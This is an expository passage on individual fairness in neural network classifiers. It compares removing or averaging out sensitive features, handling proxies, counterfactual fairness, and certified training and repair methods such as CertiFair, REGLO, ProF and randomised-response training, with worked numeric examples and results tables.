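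In principle, removing s also sacrifices no accuracy compared with other ways of making the network fair. Given any fair network that receives s, a developer can fix s at some value s₀. In each first-layer neuron, the weight on s times s₀ is then a constant, so the developer can add it to the bias and delete the input. The new network has the same neurons and makes the same decisions, because a fair network's decisions don't change with s. No fair network that receives s can therefore be more accurate than the best network of the same size without it, although ordinary training may not find that best network.

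These constructions don't guarantee fairness with a tolerance, because similar people may then differ in x as well. Fixing or averaging can also give the network inputs unlike its training data. For example, if an Adult record contains "wife", the network has to score a version of it that lists the person as male, and it has seen few or no such records. Before applying these constructions to German Credit, the developer must decide which part of the combined entry for sex and marital status is sensitive.

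### How proxies bring the discrimination back

The main objection to all this is that a classifier can ignore gender and still reproduce discrimination by gender. Suppose past recruiters rated applicants exactly as the hiring network does, and a new model learns to predict their ratings from interview score, experience and college. The college had no influence on the ratings. But at every interview score and level of experience, 90% of the applicants from College A are women and 90% of those from College B are men. For an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the predictions with the smallest average squared error are

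College A: 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × (−0.48) = 0.06

College B: 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × (−0.48) = −0.42.

Graduates of College A get the job and otherwise identical graduates of College B don't. Gender is not an input to the model, so the model is fair on its domain, but the college now has part of the effect that gender had on the old ratings.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give the general formula. If μ(x, s) is the best prediction from all features, the best prediction from x alone is

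μ(x) = sum over s of μ(x, s) × P(s | x).

So a model without s still averages over s, but it weights each sensitive value by its probability given the person's other features. The better x predicts s, the closer μ(x) comes to the prediction that uses s directly.

Fixed weights avoid this. With equal weights, graduates of both colleges get −0.18. In insurance, fixed weights give the "discrimination-free price", which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) attributes to earlier work by Lindholm and colleagues. The weights are usually each group's share of all customers. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) computes the same price with a neural network.

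So a developer may do better to train with s and average it out afterwards than to leave it out. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) recommends this because a model that has s during training doesn't need other features as surrogates for it. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) similarly aim to remove the influence of the sensitive feature while preserving that of all the others. They found that some leading fair-learning methods fail at this and create new discrimination through associated features. If s has no effect on the outcome once x is known, both approaches give the same result, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* points out for insurance prices.

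Averaging removes only the direct effect of s in the training data. If recruiters had marked down everybody from College B because most of its graduates were men, the model would learn the college's real effect on the ratings, and averaging over gender would not remove it. Averaging would not remove bias in the interview scores either.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues argue against blindness, which means ignoring sensitive features. One reason is that other data can reveal the same information, which they call redundant encoding. Years of online activity, for example, can reveal a person's sex or sexual orientation even after those fields are deleted. A feature can also mean different things in different groups. If one group steers its most talented students into engineering and another steers them into finance, an employer who ignores group membership and looks for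 finance graduates will pick the wrong people from the first group. Khedr and Shoukry also warn that dropping sensitive features is not enough, and cite evidence of discrimination in housing, criminal justice and education by systems that don't explicitly use them.

### Counterfactual fairness as a rival definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a definition that lets x change with s. It asks whether a person would have received the same decision if their sensitive value had been different from the start, along with everything that it influences. In symbols, the requirement is

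P(f_s(U) = c | x, s) = P(f_s′(U) = c | x, s)

for every class c and every other sensitive value s′. U stands for the background causes of a person's features, such as talent, that s does not influence. The term f_s′(U) is the decision that a causal model predicts for the same U under the value s′. (*NNV3* gives this name to the test in which only s changes.)

Suppose career breaks reduce every woman's experience by exactly one year. An employer who requires four years from everybody is fair on the domain. But a woman with three years would have had four as a man and would have got the job, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. A rule that requires three years from women and four from men is counterfactually fair, but it gives different decisions to a woman and a man who both have three years, so it is not fair on the domain. Neither definition therefore implies the other. Ignoring experience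 would satisfy both but would discard a useful feature.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves that a classifier can avoid discrimination through a proxy by ignoring it, if the proxy has no causal influence on the features the classifier uses. If there is an influence and it is additive and linear, the classifier can subtract it from those features first, much as the second rule adds back the year that women lost.

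A defender of domain fairness can reply that it is only meant to rule out direct use of s. People with access to the classifier can confirm a violation even if they disagree about how gender affects careers. Also, a statistical link between decisions and a sensitive feature is not always discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which a customer's expected insurance claim equals one non-sensitive feature, and the sensitive feature adds no information. Charging each customer that amount seems uncontroversial. Yet the non-sensitive feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the sensitive one, and the price fails all three of the most popular tests of group fairness. To pass the test that requires prices to be independent of the sensitive feature, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same price. A competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could still use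 the non-sensitive feature.

The reply seems right, but it supports only the modest claim that changing the gender on the form never changes the decision. This is true of the model that prefers College A, even though that model may well discriminate against men.

### Reasons to keep the sensitive feature

The sensitive feature s is useful for audits as well as training. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test that adds s back into a regression and checks whether the effects of other features change. In the college example, a model without gender gives College A an advantage of 0.48 over College B. Adding gender reduces the effect of college to 0, which identifies college as a proxy for gender. Another test is to predict s from the other features. New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not serve as proxies that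 may lead to unlawful discrimination. A company that never records s can't easily run either test, so there is a case for storing s separately and keeping it out of the deployed model.

Sometimes s should affect the decision. By the World Health Organization's cutoffs, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman who isn't pregnant but indicates anaemia in a man, so a diagnostic classifier that ignored sex would misdiagnose one of them. Sex is then not a sensitive feature in the sense used here, because changing it should sometimes change the decision. Whoever makes that exception needs to justify it for the particular decision, and the law may not allow it. European rules, for example, prohibit insurers from using gender to set prices.

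### Penalties during training

CertiFair, the framework by Khedr and Shoukry, keeps s as an input and adds a penalty for unfairness to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × penalty.

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The method also works for definitions with a tolerance, where removing s is not enough.

For each training record, the local penalty finds the similar person for whom the network's output fits the record's correct label worst. It then averages these worst losses over all the records. Suppose the record is a woman with an interview score of 1, three years of experience and the label "hire". After the sigmoid, the hiring network's output is 0.53 for her and 0.38 for the man with the same x. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.53 = 0.63, and the penalty is −ln 0.38 = 0.96. Reducing the penalty pushes the man's output towards "hire" too. In practice CertiFair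 can't compute the worst case exactly, so it uses an upper bound of the kind that verifiers calculate.

The global penalty needs no training records. It is meant to be the largest gap between the outputs of two similar people anywhere in the domain, and CertiFair bounds it with the product network. But the printed bound omits the condition that the two people are similar, so it covers any two people. For the hiring network, the largest gap between a woman and a man with the same x is 0.15 after the sigmoid, while the gap between the highest and lowest outputs in the domain is 0.62. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if the bound reaches 0, but such a network would give everybody the same score. The evidence that a useful network is fair therefore has to come from running the verifier after training.

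The results below are for the exact definition, and the certified share again counts regions, not people.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Global penalty | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Certified share | 1.77% | 97.86% | 95.31% |
| | Accuracy | 84.55% | 82.33% | 83.25% |
| German Credit | Certified share | 14.81% | 92.59% | 82.71% |
| | Accuracy | 75.30% | 72.66% | 69.66% |
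| Compas | Certified share | 47.22% | 100% | 100% |
| | Accuracy | 68.30% | 65.08% | 63.82% |
| Law School | Certified share | 34.16% | 70.10% | 86.45% |
| | Accuracy | 87.60% | 84.90% | 86.69% |

Only the two penalised Compas networks have a certificate for the whole domain. They are not trivial classifiers, since they give the positive class to 66.0% and 71.6% of people. On Law School, the local penalty did better on both measures. Khedr and Shoukry suggest the network may have been too small to keep both the global penalty and the ordinary loss low.

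Choosing λ takes some trial and error. In a German Credit experiment with a tolerance, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the certified share from 8.64% to 95.06% and lowered accuracy only from 74.33% to 73.00%. At 0.05, the certified share reached 100%, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, which is lower than if every borrower were classified as a good risk.

The table doesn't include the most informative comparison for the exact definition, a network trained without s. That network would be fair in 100% of regions by construction, so if its accuracy on Adult were close to 84.55%, there would be little reason to use either penalty there.

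### Repairing a network after training

Fu, Wang and colleagues argued in *REGLO* (2024) that training with a penalty can't guarantee fairness, because the penalty may not reach 0. Their tool instead changes the weights of a trained network until the score gap between similar people is at most ε. A larger gap requires a steep slope. For example, if changing age across its whole range moves the score by more than ε, the slope must somewhere exceed ε divided by that range. REGLO therefore searches for the linear pieces of a ReLU network with such a slope. It then calculates the smallest change to the last layer's weights that limits the gap in all of those pieces, and repeats the search in case the change has created new steep pieces.

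For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues prove that the full procedure ends with a network that meets the limit everywhere. A solution always exists because the tool can set the last layer's weights to 0, which gives everybody the same score. A smaller change can also give everybody the same decision. In the hiring network, the score is 0.2h₁ − h₂, and the gap between a woman and a man with the same x is up to 0.6. The smallest change that limits this gap to 0.1 replaces the weight −1 with about −0.286. Every score in the domain is then positive, so everybody gets the job.

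The fairness experiment repaired 30 areas that the tool had found by random sampling, rather than running the full procedure. It used German Credit, with age as the sensitive feature and a limit of 0.01 on the gap. The proven upper bound on the gap fell from 12.5 to 0.29, and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%. The largest gap a search found after the repair was 0.028, so the network still exceeded the limit somewhere in its domain.

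Ma and colleagues' tool, ProF, repairs a network so that similar people get the same class, rather than reducing the gap between their scores. It considers everyone similar to each of 100 training records. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar values in the last hidden layer. A solver then finds the smallest change to the final layer that puts all the people similar to each record in one class. The proof covers only people similar to those 100 records.

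Across nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, the repair reduced the average share of records at which the network was unfair from 10.56% to 0.43% over the full datasets. Among 100,000 random inputs from each domain, the average share fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, and a repair took about 18 seconds. In four of the nine cases, Ma and colleagues found no violation in either the dataset or the random inputs, but the repair doesn't prove that those four networks are fair on their whole domains.

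ProF can also handle small tolerances, which fixing s can't. With a tolerance on one feature, such as one hour of work per week in Adult, ProF reduced the average share of unfair records from 6.68% to 0.52%. For the exact definition, fixing s in the original network would have reduced the share to 0. The paper doesn't compare the accuracy of the two approaches.

### Training with randomly altered sensitive values

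Zhang and Sun try to make verification after training unnecessary by starting from a provably fair network and updating it only in ways that preserve fairness.

The method starts from a network with tiny random weights. Zhang and Sun suggest setting each weight at random to +e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰ (about ±0.000045). Fairify certified networks of this kind for all six datasets, taking between 2.3 minutes for German Credit and 38.1 minutes for Adult. The proofs were presumably this quick because such a network gives everyone nearly the same score.

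The updates use randomised response, a technique from survey research. People who answer a sensitive question follow a random rule that sometimes makes them give a false answer, so no single answer reveals the truth. Here the training program applies the rule to s. Each time it uses a record, it keeps the true sensitive value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of sensitive values, and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. The label stays the same. With two values, γ = 0 gives p = 1/2, so the network sees a coin toss in place of the person's gender. A larger γ lets more of the true values through.

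Zhang and Sun choose γ using a lemma about gradients, which measure how the score responds to each weight. According to the lemma, a fair network stays fair after an update if the gradient of each weight is the same for all sensitive values or adds up to 0 over them. For a weight that multiplies gender directly, the gradient is proportional to the gender code. If the codes are −1 and 1, choosing between them by coin toss makes the gradient's expected value 0. If they are 0 and 1, as in the hiring network, no choice of γ makes it 0, so the developer would have to recode gender first.

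The trained networks were fair at every test record in all six datasets. On average, their accuracy was 0.66 percentage points lower than that of networks trained the ordinary way.

| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (age) | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| Adult (race) | 83.30% | 83.24% |
| Adult (gender) | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| Bank Marketing (age) | 89.00% | 88.51% |
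| German Credit (age) | 75.50% | 75.50% |
| German Credit (gender) | 75.50% | 75.00% |
| Compas (race) | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Health (gender) | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Law School (gender) | 84.41% | 84.40% |

Only Compas shows a large loss. On Adult, training for 100 passes through the data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. The method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters, which reached 84.93% accuracy on Adult.

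### How far the guarantee goes

Zhang and Sun's proof supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that their training guarantees fairness on the whole domain. They prove that the network is "expected to be individually fair" after an update, which describes the average over many random draws of s, whereas any actual update uses one set of draws.

The one-weight classifier, score = x + vs with codes −1 and 1, shows the difference. It starts out fair with v = 0. Suppose the program uses γ = 0, and takes the learning rate of 0.01 and the batches of 64 records from the paper's experiments. If the network's errors are about 0.5 in size, each record on its own would move v by 0.005, up or down depending on the coin toss. The expected change is 0, but the typical change for a batch is

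0.005/√64 ≈ 0.0006.

After one update, v is almost certainly no longer 0, and about 0.06% of the domain is unfair.

Zhang and Sun bound this variation. If a change based on one record has variance σ², the probability that a change based on δ records exceeds a threshold τ is at most σ²/(δτ²). Larger batches therefore make large changes rare, but on a continuous domain even a small effect of s at the cutoff breaks exact fairness.

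The lemma about gradients also has a gap. Its proof replaces the change in the score with a linear approximation, which is accurate for small steps but leaves out a remainder. The proof doesn't bound that remainder, even though training repeats the step thousands of times.

A verifier could have settled the matter for these particular networks, but the paper reports running Fairify only on the starting networks. The evidence about the trained networks is their perfect test-set result, and they could still be unfair on other inputs. Results from Ma and colleagues give some reason for caution. One of their comparison methods fine-tunes a trained network on records with the sensitive value flipped and the label unchanged. This resembles Zhang and Sun's updates, but without starting from a fair network. The method reduced the average share of unfair records from 10.56% to 4.13%, but the share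 rose in three of the nine cases.

Fixing s at one value when the network makes predictions would guarantee that each of Zhang and Sun's networks is fair on its whole domain under the exact definition. The networks are already fair at every test record, so this would not change any decision in the test set, and the accuracies in the table would stay the same.
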